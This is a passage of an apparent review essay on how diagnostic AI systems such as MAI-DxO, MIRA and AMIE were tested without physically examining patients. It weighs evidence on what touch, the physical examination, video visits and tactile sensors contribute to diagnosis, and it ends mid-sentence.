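The physicians took the test under the same conditions, typing their requests to the Gatekeeper in a chat window. This makes the comparison of reasoning fair in one respect, but it removes the physicians' most obvious advantage, the ability to see and touch a patient. In the 2025 version, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain were right in 20% of cases. They could not look anything up, partly because the published cases are online. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on the *Science* study, gives a similar 22% for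 physicians without reference materials, so textbooks and internet searches account for the rise to 36%.

Specialists might have narrowed the gap further. According to the Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026), hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or to a team, and the study tested neither. The same report attributes much of the system's improvement to better underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 producing the best results.

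Another objection to the 2025 study is that its cases were all rare or complicated. The emergency cases address this because they came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of records from real visits to an American emergency department. The AI was still given the findings, since the department's nurses and physicians had taken the measurements and examined the patients.

Nori and colleagues have some evidence that findings matter to a strong reasoner. Language models working without the panel diagnosed 30–50% of cases correctly when they ordered few tests, and 70–79% when they ordered many. Better models also tend to order more tests, so the extra findings do not explain the whole difference. But even the best model did not get far by reasoning from a two-sentence summary alone.

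EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients in the emergency department and elsewhere at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Somebody will have to collect the findings in that study while the system is working.

### MIRA and the recorded examination

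In June 2026 *Nature* published studies of two more systems, MIRA and AMIE. MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) comes from a group led by Jakob Kather at TU Dresden. It works inside a sealed copy of an electronic health record, where it can take a history, order blood tests and scans, interpret the results, prescribe drugs, plan surgery and admit the patient. MIRA has eleven tools with more than 85,000 options between them, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

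The group tested MIRA on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and compared it with ten physicians on 311 of them. TU Dresden (2026) reports that MIRA matched the physicians and in some areas exceeded their diagnostic accuracy. The eight diagnoses included cholecystitis, appendicitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis, all conditions in which physicians traditionally rely on feeling the abdomen.

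MIRA could not touch a patient. It took the patient's history from a second AI agent, which played the patient and, according to Nature Asia, gave answers that matched the histories in clinical notes. For the physical examination, it queried the database, which returned whatever the emergency physician had written down. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's referees objected to an early draft's wording on this point and asked the researchers to make clear that the system "does not perform an actual multimodal physical exam".

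The referees' other criticisms also concern where the information came from. One wrote that an AI patient reciting a documented history turned history-taking into extracting information, whereas clinicians have to find things out under uncertainty. Another pointed out that the simulation returned "N/A" whenever MIRA requested a test the hospital had not done. Microsoft's researchers had abandoned almost the same reply because it gave hints.

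The choice of cases probably made the findings given to the AI look more sufficient for diagnosis than they are. According to a third referee, the researchers had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, and everyone left had been ill enough to be admitted to hospital. A missing finding matters least in records that lead to a clear diagnosis. The *New England Journal* cases have the same bias because each ends with an established diagnosis.

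The referees also doubted the comparison with physicians. In the draft they read, the human group consisted of four residents and two specialists, none of them board-certified in emergency medicine. The draft reported that the system matched 94.6% of patients' existing medications and the physicians matched 5.1%, but the physicians could write "continue home meds", which the scoring counted as no match. The published study used a larger group of physicians, but this did not solve the basic problem that the task was, in one referee's words, "optimized for an AI agent not a human".

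### AMIE's consultations with actors

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's research system for medical conversation. It collects part of its information by interviewing a person, who can misunderstand a question or leave something out. In most AMIE studies, that person is a patient actor who has learned the details of an invented case.

The *Nature* study covered treatment over several visits, and The Decoder reports that AMIE's plans for treatment and testing were more accurate than the physicians'. An earlier version of the study, the 2025 preprint *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. AMIE and the physicians both communicated with the actors by typing.

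Text chat suits a language model better than a physician, who would normally notice how a patient walks in and sits down. It also rules out physical examination, so the study can show that AMIE interviews and plans well, but not whether it would compare less favorably with physicians who could examine patients by hand. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona National Supercomputing Centre, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), describes AMIE and MIRA as research developments, which hospitals are not yet using.

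### AMIE in a real clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used real patients instead of actors and let the physicians practise normally. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their visit. A physician watched every conversation by screen-sharing, ready to stop it. AMIE asked about the complaint and listed possible diagnoses. The patient's clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

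Two patients did not attend their appointments, which left 98 for analysis. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%), among its first three suggestions in 73 (75%) and its first suggestion in 55 (56%).

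These results are impressive for a system that could only exchange text. AMIE could not see the patients' medical records, hear their voices or look at their skin, although 13 of the 98 cases were rashes, bites or other skin problems. The patients' descriptions were evidently enough for AMIE to include the right diagnosis most of the time.

Brodeur and colleagues do not name the ten diagnoses that AMIE missed. Eight of AMIE's ten lists for those cases scored 3 on a five-point scale, where a 4 would have counted as correct, so most were near misses. But it is impossible to tell whether a missing physical finding or poor reasoning caused the misses.

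AMIE recorded its working list of diagnoses after each exchange. When its first choice was right, the list had usually been good early on and improved with further questions. When its first choice was wrong, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, even though AMIE had become more confident. This is the expected pattern if the missing information could not be obtained by asking. The data also fit the explanation the researchers prefer, which is premature closure. A diagnostician settles on an answer too soon and stops testing it, as physicians do too.

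A panel of physicians rated the diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the clinicians without knowing who had produced them. They judged the lists of diagnoses equally good in 67 cases, preferred the clinician's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. Their separate scores for the lists showed no significant difference in quality. They rated the plans equally safe and about equally appropriate. But they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical, with top marks in 91 cases against 73 for AMIE, and better value for money, with top marks in 86 against 66.

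The missing findings may explain the clinicians' advantage here. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE had less information about each patient, so it reasonably kept more diagnoses open and proposed more investigation. A clinician who can press on a sore back or look into an ear may be able to skip a scan. If so, the sensing limit would cause extra tests and expense before it caused wrong diagnoses. But the clinicians also had the patients' records and knew what their own clinic could easily arrange, and either could have produced the same advantage.

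The study cannot separate these explanations because nobody measured what the examination added. The clinicians did not list their diagnoses before touching the patient and again afterwards. Some visits were by phone or video, so those clinicians could not have felt anything either. Comparing in-person with remote visits would be confounded because patients who need an examination are more likely to come in.

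Several features of the study favoured one side or the other. The clinicians could read AMIE's transcript before the visit, and did so in 44 of the 60 cases for which they returned a survey. Reading it may have improved their own diagnoses, but it may also have made AMIE look more accurate. In 35 cases the final diagnosis was the clinician's judgement alone, without a specialist's opinion or a confirming test, and a clinician who had just read AMIE's list might lean towards it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also cut the longer list in each pair to the length of the shorter one, to hide which came from AMIE, and the list they cut was usually AMIE's.

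The patients were a relatively easy group for a system that cannot examine people by touch. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Only six of the 98 had abdominal pain or other digestive symptoms. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, though one questioned a patient further to rule out a possible emergency. The woman with the inflamed gallbladder would probably not have been in this study, since she went to an emergency department.

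### AMIE on video and the signs that actors can perform

*Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes Google's next version, AMIE (Video), which talks with a patient by video call. One part of the system handles the conversation, another reasons about the diagnosis in the background, and a third watches and listens for clinical signs. This division lets the system keep talking at a normal pace while it works on the diagnosis.

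Fifteen patient actors took part in 300 consultations covering 100 scenarios. Each scenario went to AMIE (Video), to a text-only AMIE, and to one of ten primary care physicians working by video. Another 20 physicians rated the results. They rated AMIE (Video) level with the primary care physicians on history-taking, diagnostic accuracy, treatment and communication, and higher, on average, at eliciting physical signs and guiding the actors through examining themselves.

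In this test, the system collected its own findings. For many signs, patients can do the physical part of the examination themselves. They can press on their abdomen and report where it hurts, or push against a wall to show weakness, while the system checks the video for a wince or an uneven movement. A physician on a video call is limited to the same methods. The result therefore shows that AMIE (Video) was more thorough than physicians when neither could touch the patient, but not how either would compare with a physician in the room.

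The physicians may also have done less examination over video out of habit, because in ordinary practice they ask a patient to come in when they want to examine them properly. AMIE's extra thoroughness did not give it a clear lead in diagnostic accuracy, which suggests that a good history was often enough to reach the diagnosis in these scenarios.

The scenarios leave out much of what a physical examination is meant to find, because Palepu and Schaekermann restricted them to conditions that actors can portray convincingly. An actor can limp, breathe fast, look confused, slur a few words or even perform Murphy's sign by catching their breath at the right moment. But a healthy actor cannot produce a heart murmur, yellow eyes, a swollen joint, an enlarged liver or a hard lump in the breast, because these signs come from changes in the body. A test with actors therefore favours signs that a patient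 shows through behaviour, which are also the ones that cameras and microphones pick up best.

Actors also alter the signs they can perform. A real patient with early appendicitis may have vague pain that shifts, and may flinch because the examiner's hands are cold. The actor follows a script and gives the correct response when somebody asks for the right manoeuvre. The system still has to see the wince, but the writer of the scenario has already decided what it means. In some of the automated tests that Google used during development, the system received visual findings as text. A simulated patient with Parkinson's disease supplied a written description of the small, cramped handwriting it was supposedly holding up to the camera.

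Google's targeted tests found that AMIE (Video) made occasional errors in perception, and Palepu and Schaekermann write that studies with real patients are needed before drawing any conclusion about its usefulness. A useful trial would include patients with physical signs that actors cannot simulate, and a physician would then examine each of them in person to record what the video call had missed.

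### Patients as the source of findings

A system that cannot examine people depends on what they report, and a University of Oxford study shows how much can go wrong when they report it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some participants used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

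When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

The models had the same medical knowledge in both tests. Participants' descriptions often left out details that a physician would have wanted, and the models frequently mentioned a relevant condition that the participant then did not choose. A sense of touch would not have solved either problem.

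The study probably understates what patients can do for themselves, because the participants were not ill and were relaying someone else's symptoms from a page. A person in severe pain is unlikely to forget to mention it. The models are also old, and they mostly relied on users to volunteer information. In the Boston clinic, AMIE asked the questions itself and checked its understanding with the patient before offering an opinion. The two studies differ too much to compare their scores directly, but a chatbot that interviews people well should miss less information than one that leaves them to decide what matters.

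Bean's result gives reason to doubt that an AI system can simply rely on patients to examine themselves by touch. If people leave out symptoms they have just read on a page, they may also press in the wrong place or fail to mention that something feels hard. A video system can monitor and correct them to some extent.

### Prescribing without an examination

Utah has begun to let AI systems prescribe for real patients, in tasks that avoid most of these difficulties. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a state-approved pilot started on October 5, 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then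 checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

Neither task requires touching the patient, which is probably part of the reason they came first. Acne is visible, so patients can show or describe it. For a renewal, a clinician has usually already examined the patient and made the diagnosis, and the AI system works from those findings. Low risk must have mattered too, since a poorly chosen acne cream does less harm than a missed appendicitis.

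Even a prescription renewal can depend on a new physical finding. Someone taking a blood pressure drug needs a recent reading, which they can take at home with a cuff. Someone whose heart failure medicine has stopped working may have swollen ankles and fluid in the lungs, and a system that only asks whether anything has changed relies on the patient to have noticed.

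## Studies of what the physical examination adds to a diagnosis

Since the 1970s, physicians have tried to measure how much the physical examination adds to what patients tell them. These studies give a rough idea of what an AI system misses when it can only talk to patients.

### Crediting each diagnosis to history, examination or tests

Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, studied 80 new patients at a British outpatient clinic. Each physician wrote down a diagnosis after reading the general practitioner's letter and taking a history, and another after examining the patient. Two months later, the researchers compared these diagnoses with the final one. The letter and history had been enough to diagnose 66 patients. The examination helped in seven others, and laboratory tests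 in the remaining seven.

Two later studies with similar designs produced similar results. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) describes one of them, an American study by Peterson and colleagues. The other, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), covered 100 patients in India, two of whom never received a diagnosis. *Clinical Skill* appears to give the Indian study's figures for examination and tests.

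| Study | Patients with results | History | Examination | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1975 | 80 | 82.5% | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| United States, 1992 | 80 | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| India, 2000 | 98 | 79% | 8% | 13% |

The way the British study counted diagnoses favoured the history over the examination. Hampton and colleagues left out 40 patients referred for high blood pressure because they had already been diagnosed from a physical sign. Including them would raise the examination's share from 9% to 39%. Some GPs had also found a physical sign, such as a heart murmur or a lump in the neck, before referring the patient, so some diagnoses credited to the history may have depended partly on that earlier examination.

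A physical examination involves more than touch. It also includes measuring blood pressure with a cuff and listening for murmurs with a stethoscope. All six patients whose diagnosis changed after the examination had heart or circulation problems. Even without a sense of touch, a machine with a cuff and an electronic stethoscope might have provided much of what the examination added.

The examination seems to matter more in patients ill enough to be admitted to hospital. *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients* (Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen, 2011) covered 442 such patients in Israel. According to HealthExec's *AIM*, a senior resident examined each patient, reviewed the basic tests, recorded a diagnosis and noted which information had helped most. She was right in 80% of cases, and a hospital physician who repeated the process was right in 84%. The history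 alone helped most in about 20% of cases, the history and examination together in about another 40%, and the history plus basic tests, with or without the examination, in a further 33%.

The examination therefore contributed to the diagnosis in at least 40% of cases, several times its share among outpatients. But Paley and colleagues counted the examination whenever it helped alongside the history, while the outpatient studies counted it only when it changed the diagnosis. The Hospitalist also points out that the study involved only one resident at one hospital.

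### Why the order of information matters

In the outpatient studies, physicians took the history first, so it got credit for every diagnosis it could settle, including those the examination could also have settled. Suppose that in 60 of 100 patients, either the history or the examination alone would be enough for a diagnosis. In another 16 only the history would be enough, in 10 only the examination, and in 14 only a test. If the physician takes the history first, it gets credit for 76 diagnoses and the examination for 10. If the physician examines every patient before asking anything, the examination gets credit for 70 and the history for 16.

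The identity behind the data-processing inequality also applies here. If *H* is the history and *T* is the examination findings, then *I(D; H) + I(D; T | H) = I(D; T) + I(D; H | T)*, so information about the diagnosis that the two share is counted toward whichever comes first.

Taking the history first is the right order for studies to follow when the AI system can only talk to patients. A hospital system would also have blood tests and scans, so the relevant figure is how many diagnoses the examination adds to the history, tests and scans combined. The outpatient studies don't provide that figure because tests came last. If tests could have settled eight of the ten cases that needed an examination, a system that left out the examination would miss only two diagnoses.

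Counting final diagnoses also misses the examination's role in ruling out other conditions. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* reports that the examination and urgent laboratory tests did little to suggest the correct diagnosis but more to eliminate the alternatives. In the American outpatient study, physicians' confidence in the correct diagnosis rose from 7.1 to 8.2 out of 10 after the examination. In the British study, the examination changed the expected management of seven patients, five of them because their disease now seemed less serious. This fits the Boston clinic study, in which AMIE did worse than the clinicians on plans but not on diagnoses.

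### Cases in which nobody examined the patient

An examination that adds little on average can still be crucial for a particular patient. Verghese bases his warning about unexamined patients on accounts of oversights collected in *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors* (Verghese, Charlton and colleagues, 2015). The 208 accounts came from physicians invited by email and social media. In 63% of them, nobody had performed the examination. In 14%, the examiner found the right sign but misinterpreted it, and in 11% the examiner missed the sign or did not look for it.

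The oversight led to a missed or delayed diagnosis in 76% of the accounts, no treatment or late treatment in 42%, and unnecessary exposure to radiation or contrast dye in 17%. Most often, two physicians had missed the finding. Verghese and colleagues estimate that more care with the skin, abdomen, groin and genitourinary area could have prevented half the oversights.

In the textbook chapter *The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine*, Verghese and McGee describe a patient who was diagnosed with gastroenteritis but had a strangulated loop of bowel in a hernia. Another patient, who had chest pain, was already in the cardiac catheterisation laboratory and had been injected with contrast dye before anyone noticed the shingles rash. An examiner might have had to feel for the hernia, but could have found the rash just by looking under the patient's clothes.

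These accounts cannot give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many examinations physicians skipped without consequences. Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam* reports that the survey went to 5,000 physicians, but 208 divided by 5,000 is only the share who had a story and sent it in, and those with a dramatic one probably had more reason to reply. The survey also did not ask about examinations that misled the physician or led to needless tests.

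*Diagnostic Errors and the Bedside Clinical Examination* (Clark, Derakhshan and Desai, 2018) reports that systematic reviews attribute the largest share of diagnostic errors, and possibly a majority, to inadequate history-taking and examination. This finding groups history-taking with examination, so it does not show how many errors a better interview alone would have prevented.

*Factors associated with delayed diagnosis of appendicitis in adults* gives the total number of patients, although it counts recorded checks rather than harm to patients. Generalists recorded checking for mild irritation of the abdominal lining in 33 of 40 patients, and other physicians in only 66 of 207. Both groups found it in almost three-quarters of the patients they checked. The other physicians probably missed the sign in some of the 141 patients for whom they recorded no check, but the share may be lower than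 three-quarters because physicians tend to check when they already suspect appendicitis.

### How accurate the hand is

Abdominal rigidity is a good test of what touch can contribute, because the examiner feels the muscles tighten. It is a sign of inflammation in the lining of the abdomen. Guarding is a similar tensing in response to pressure, and rebound tenderness is pain when the examiner suddenly releases the pressure.

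Rigidity, guarding and rebound tenderness are each only modest evidence of appendicitis. RCEMLearning's *Likelihood Ratios* gives pooled likelihood ratios of 2.96 for rigidity and 2.48 for guarding. Ebell's review for family physicians gives 2.0 for rebound tenderness in adults and 3.0 in children. The absence of these signs is not reliably reassuring either. *Acute Appendicitis* gives a range of 0 to 0.86 for absent rebound tenderness, where 1 would mean that its absence does not change the probability of appendicitis.

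Rigidity may be stronger evidence that a patient is seriously ill, whatever the cause, but it is rare. In *Development and validation of risk prediction models for high-risk patients*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) had triage nurses in China check 2,471 patients with acute abdominal pain. The nurses recorded muscle tension in 18 of the 358 patients who went on to have high-risk outcomes, such as surgery or admission, and in one of the other 2,113. The likelihood ratio is about 106, but this figure depends heavily on that one patient. Because 95% of the high-risk patients did not have the sign, a soft abdomen was weak evidence that a patient was safe.

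Clinicians do better when they combine findings. *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain* (Tans, Struyf and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 emergency department studies and found that neither guarding nor rebound tenderness met its threshold for a useful warning sign. But in one of the studies, the clinician's overall judgement, made without blood tests or scans, had a ratio of 10.6 for appendicitis and 24.6 for bowel obstruction. That judgement included the history, so these ratios don't measure the value of touch alone. Ebell reports a ratio of only 3.5 for a surgeon's first impression of appendicitis in adults.

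Some examinations by touch add almost nothing to a diagnosis. When physicians suspected appendicitis, they traditionally put a finger in the rectum to check for tenderness. *The Role of Digital Rectal Examination for Diagnosis of Acute Appendicitis* pooled 19 studies with 7,511 patients and found likelihood ratios of 1.24 for a positive test and 0.85 for a negative one. Neither differed significantly from 1, the value at which a test result doesn't change the probability of disease.

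Accuracy also depends on whether two examiners would find the same thing. Researchers measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *p₀* is the proportion of patients on whom the examiners agree, and *pₑ* is the proportion expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of patients and would be expected to agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5. Verghese and McGee call 0.2 to 0.4 fair agreement, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial.

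Examiners agree moderately at best on most abdominal signs. In *Interexaminer reliability in physical examination of pediatric patients with abdominal pain*, residents and senior physicians examined 68 children, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from −0.04 to 0.38. Senior physicians and surgeons reached 0.54 on rebound tenderness. A robot that pressed with the same force each time might be more consistent, but the child could still react differently at the second examination.

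Doctors may agree more easily on lumps than on signs that depend on how the patient reacts to being pressed. *The interrater variation of ED abdominal examination findings* reports almost perfect agreement between residents and senior physicians on whether patients had an abdominal mass, but only moderate agreement on guarding and tenderness.

However, doctors can rarely tell what a lump is by feeling it. A hard lump in the breast may be cancer or a harmless growth, and doctors use imaging and often a biopsy to find out. In a rectal examination for prostate cancer, the doctor can feel only the back of the gland and so can miss a tumour at the front. In both organs, what doctors feel can lead to further tests, but it cannot confirm cancer or rule it out.

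### From a rigid abdomen to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a finding should change a diagnosis. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

*odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a patient's history suggests a 25% chance of appendicitis, or odds of 1 to 3. If the physician feels a rigid abdomen, multiplying those odds by the finding's likelihood ratio of 2.96 gives odds of 0.99 to 1, a probability of about 50%. The finding doubles the probability but leaves the diagnosis uncertain.

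Suppose a radiologist does an ultrasound scan instead. *Surgeon-Performed Ultrasound in Diagnosing Acute Cholecystitis and Appendicitis* gives a ratio of 11.0 for a positive scan by a radiologist, which raises the odds to 3.67 to 1 and the probability to 79%. A negative scan has a ratio of 0.29, which lowers the probability to 9%. The table applies the same calculation to other findings, starting from 25% each time.

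| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound tenderness in an adult | 2.0 | 40% |
| Rigid abdomen | 2.96 | 50% |
| Surgeon's ultrasound positive | 5.16 | 63% |
| Surgeon's ultrasound negative | 0.52 | 15% |
| Radiologist's ultrasound positive | 11.0 | 79% |
| Radiologist's ultrasound negative | 0.29 | 9% |
| White cell count and C-reactive protein both raised | 23.3 | 89% |

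The blood test result comes from RCEMLearning, and the test does not require anyone to press on the abdomen. Its confidence interval is very wide, from 6.9 to 84.8, but even the lower end is more than twice the ratio for rigidity. The ultrasound study was small, with 15 confirmed cases of appendicitis, and the interval for a radiologist's positive scan runs from 2.8 to 43.4. Multiplying the ratios for rigidity and rebound tenderness would count the same evidence twice, because both signs come from the same inflamed lining.

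A larger study also found positive scans informative, but negative ones much less so. *Diagnostic Performance of Ultrasound in Adult Appendicitis* (Lock and Necas, 2026) reviewed 331 adults in New Zealand. Ultrasound detected 60% of appendicitis cases and was correctly negative in 98% of patients without it. If a patient had a 25% chance of appendicitis before the scan, a positive result would raise it to about 90%, but a negative result would lower it only to about 12%. Negative results were less informative partly because the study counted a scan as negative if the sonographer could not find the appendix.

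Computed tomography (CT) is the usual next step. Oh (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Non-Contrast CT for Acute Appendicitis in the Emergency Department*, writes that CT with contrast dye is widely regarded as the gold standard, although the dye may be unsafe for people with kidney disease or certain allergies. When a good CT scan is available, feeling the abdomen adds little to the diagnosis of appendicitis, but it can still help doctors decide who needs the scan.

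### Video visits compared with visits in person

Video consultations are a more direct test, because the clinician can see and hear the patient but not touch them. Demaerschalk, Pines and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine*, studied 2,393 patients who had a video visit at the Mayo Clinic for a new problem between March and June 2020. Each also had an in-person visit in the same department within 90 days. The two diagnoses matched for 86.9% of patients.

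Agreement was 96.0% in psychiatry and psychology and 77.3% in ear, nose and throat medicine. It was 88.4% for specialists overall and 81.3% in primary care, where patients' problems are less sorted by type. Among types of disease, it ranged from 96.8% for tumours to 64.7% for ear disease. Demaerschalk and colleagues also cite smaller, older studies that found 40% agreement in rheumatology, 61–80% for muscle and joint complaints, 75% in dermatology and 88% in neurosurgery.

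Agreement was lower when the in-person diagnosis required a physical examination, a biopsy or neurological tests. But not all the specialties with low agreement depend on touch. Diagnosing ear disease mostly requires looking inside the ear with a lighted instrument, which the patients did not have at home. Diagnosing skin disease often requires a sharp image. Rheumatology depends more on touch, because the physician feels the joints for swelling, but its agreement figure comes from a study published in 2000 that used a low-cost video link.

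The 13.1% rate of differing diagnoses probably overstates how much was lost without an examination. The in-person visit took place a median of four weeks later, by which time the illness could have developed and new test results could have arrived. Clinicians also sometimes disagree when both see the patient in person. In an earlier study that Demaerschalk and colleagues cite, agreement was 75% for video visits and 81% for face-to-face visits. *Telehealth Clinical Appropriateness and Quality* questions whether the traditional examination is accurate enough to be the standard for remote care.

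Other features of the Mayo study could have made video look better than it was. Many patients may have arrived with thorough investigations from other hospitals, which would help explain the high agreement on tumours. In that case, as in the tests of diagnostic AI, someone else had already collected the important findings. The in-person clinician could also read the record of the video visit. However, patients with simple problems may have had no reason to return in person, and losing these easy cases would have made video look worse.

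The reviewers judged that 166 of the 313 mismatched diagnoses could have harmed the patient's health and that 36 did, affecting 1.5% of all the patients. Some of the harm in primary care might have been avoided if the first visit had been in person.

Patients can sometimes do the touching part of an examination themselves, as Google's AMIE (Video) asks them to do. *Standardized Exam of the Abdomen Protocol Through Telemedicine in the Emergency Department* (Abdul-Nabi, Arabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this without AI on 103 stable patients in Beirut. The patients watched a two-minute video, pressed on seven areas of their own abdomen and reported any pain. A resident and then a senior physician examined them without knowing the results.

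In the right lower abdomen, where appendicitis usually hurts, the patients' findings agreed with the resident's at a kappa of 0.47 and with the senior physician's at 0.36. The two physicians' agreement with each other was not much better, at 0.55. In the right upper abdomen, where the gallbladder lies, the patients' kappa was 0.13. Self-examination might therefore help with suspected appendicitis but would be a poor way to assess the woman with the inflamed gallbladder. The study also excluded people with severe pain, whom a remote system would most need to identify.

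### When touch is decisive and when a scan can replace it

Touch is hardest to replace when physicians cannot make the diagnosis from a scan or laboratory test and have to feel the sign. Verghese and McGee list Parkinson's disease among the conditions that physicians diagnose mainly by examination. A camera can record the tremor and slow movement, but the examiner has to move the patient's arm to feel its stiffness. They also write that a positive blood test for rheumatoid arthritis is probably a false positive if the patient has none of the typical symptoms and signs, which include joint swelling that the physician can feel. But many other conditions on their list, such as psoriasis, shingles and Bell's palsy, have mainly visible signs.

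Some findings, like Murphy's sign, require the examiner's hands to produce them but not to detect them. In a patient with sudden, lasting vertigo, the physician turns the head quickly and watches how the eyes respond. A reassuring result from this test combined with two other eye checks has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 for a stroke at the back of the brain, which makes such a stroke very unlikely.

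Physicians can also feel through an instrument. They can push a metal probe into a diabetic foot ulcer and feel whether it hits hard, gritty bone. If the probe doesn't hit bone, the likelihood ratio for bone infection is 0.2, which would lower a typical starting probability of 65% to about 27%. A force sensor on the probe might detect the same contact.

For appendicitis and many other diseases deep in the abdomen, a scan gives more information than examination by hand, if someone has the skill to perform and read it. In *Interobserver agreement of an ED PoCUS video training dataset*, physicians judged ultrasound videos of children's appendixes. Experienced physicians agreed on appendicitis with a kappa of 0.78, but novices reached only 0.31, no better than many results for examination by hand.

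Clinicians who have no scanner must rely more on the physical examination. *Role of Point-of-Care Diagnostics in Lower- and Middle-Income Countries and Austere Environments* urges clinicians in such places to strengthen their history-taking and examination, partly so that they can use their limited equipment on the right patients. At a rural clinic hours from a hospital, a rigid abdomen that raises the chance of appendicitis from 25% to 50% could justify sending the patient there.

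## Bench experiments on artificial touch

An AI system that examined patients by touch would need a sensor to measure contact and a way to infer from the measurements what lies under the skin. Some sensors already pick up finer detail than a fingertip can. Interpreting the measurements is harder, and most of the evidence on how well it can be done comes from tests on silicone phantoms.

### How a sensor turns contact into data

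In a resistive sensor, pressure squeezes a conductive polymer and lowers its electrical resistance. A circuit reads the resistance at each point of a grid to produce a coarse pressure map. FlexiTac, an open-source design that *TacO* (2026) compares with several others, has a grid of 12 by 32 points. Resistive sensors are cheap and thin, but most measure only the force at right angles to the surface. Their readings also depend partly on how hard something pressed a moment earlier, an effect called hysteresis.

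In a capacitive sensor, pressure pushes two electrodes closer together, which raises their capacitance (the charge they store at a given voltage). The sensor responds to very light contact but also picks up electrical interference.

A piezoelectric sensor contains a material that generates a voltage under strain. It can follow vibrations of thousands of cycles a second, which makes it good at detecting texture or the start of a slip. But the charge it produces leaks away, and *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) notes that such sensors cannot measure a constant load. On its own, a piezoelectric sensor would be a poor choice for measuring a slow, steady press on an abdomen.

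The best-known camera-based design is GelSight. Lights inside the sensor shine on a soft, clear gel with a reflective coating, and a camera films the coating from behind. When an object dents the gel, each slope of the dent reflects the light differently. Software calculates the angle of the surface at every pixel and uses those angles to reconstruct the dent's shape. *Classification of Vision-Based Tactile Sensors* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes brightness-based designs like this one from designs that track the movement of markers in the gel. Markers also reveal shear, the sideways part of a force. Engineers calibrate either kind against known forces to get a reading in newtons.

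The sensor figures in the table are typical values from a survey of robot learning by Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. The fingertip spacing follows from the fingertip's density of about 241 touch units per square centimetre.

| Sensor | Finest detail | Speed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive | Millimetres | Tens of hertz | Pressure |
| Capacitive | Millimetres | About 100 hertz | Mostly pressure |
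| Piezoelectric | Millimetres | Thousands of hertz | Changes in pressure, vibration |
| Camera behind gel | Tens to hundreds of micrometres | 30–60 hertz | Shape, pressure and shear |
| Human fingertip | Touch units about 0.6 mm apart | Hundreds of hertz | Pressure, shear, vibration and temperature |

Camera-based sensors resolve finer detail than a fingertip but are too slow to catch the brief vibrations of a slip. Piezoelectric sensors can catch those vibrations but resolve less detail. Zhang and Deng conclude that no sensor type matches human skin on resolution, speed and force at once. Of these, speed probably matters least for palpation, since an examiner presses slowly.

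Force range varies more between individual devices than between types of sensor. *Non-Imaging Optical Tactile Sensors for Robotics* (2026) lists an optical-fibre sensor for instrument tips that can distinguish forces 5 millinewtons (mN) apart, over a range of 5 newtons in either direction. A healthy fingertip can feel a nylon filament that presses with less than 1 mN and can bear tens of newtons. But people don't judge force very precisely. *Shaft-integrated Force Sensing with Transformer-based Dynamics Compensation for Telesurgery* (Yang, Boone and colleagues, 2026) cites 12.5% as the average change in force that a hand can notice.

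### Working out stiffness from a press

The simplest way to measure stiffness is to press a rounded tip into the tissue and record both the force and the depth. In the 1880s the physicist Heinrich Hertz worked out how the two are related for a hard sphere on a soft, uniform material:

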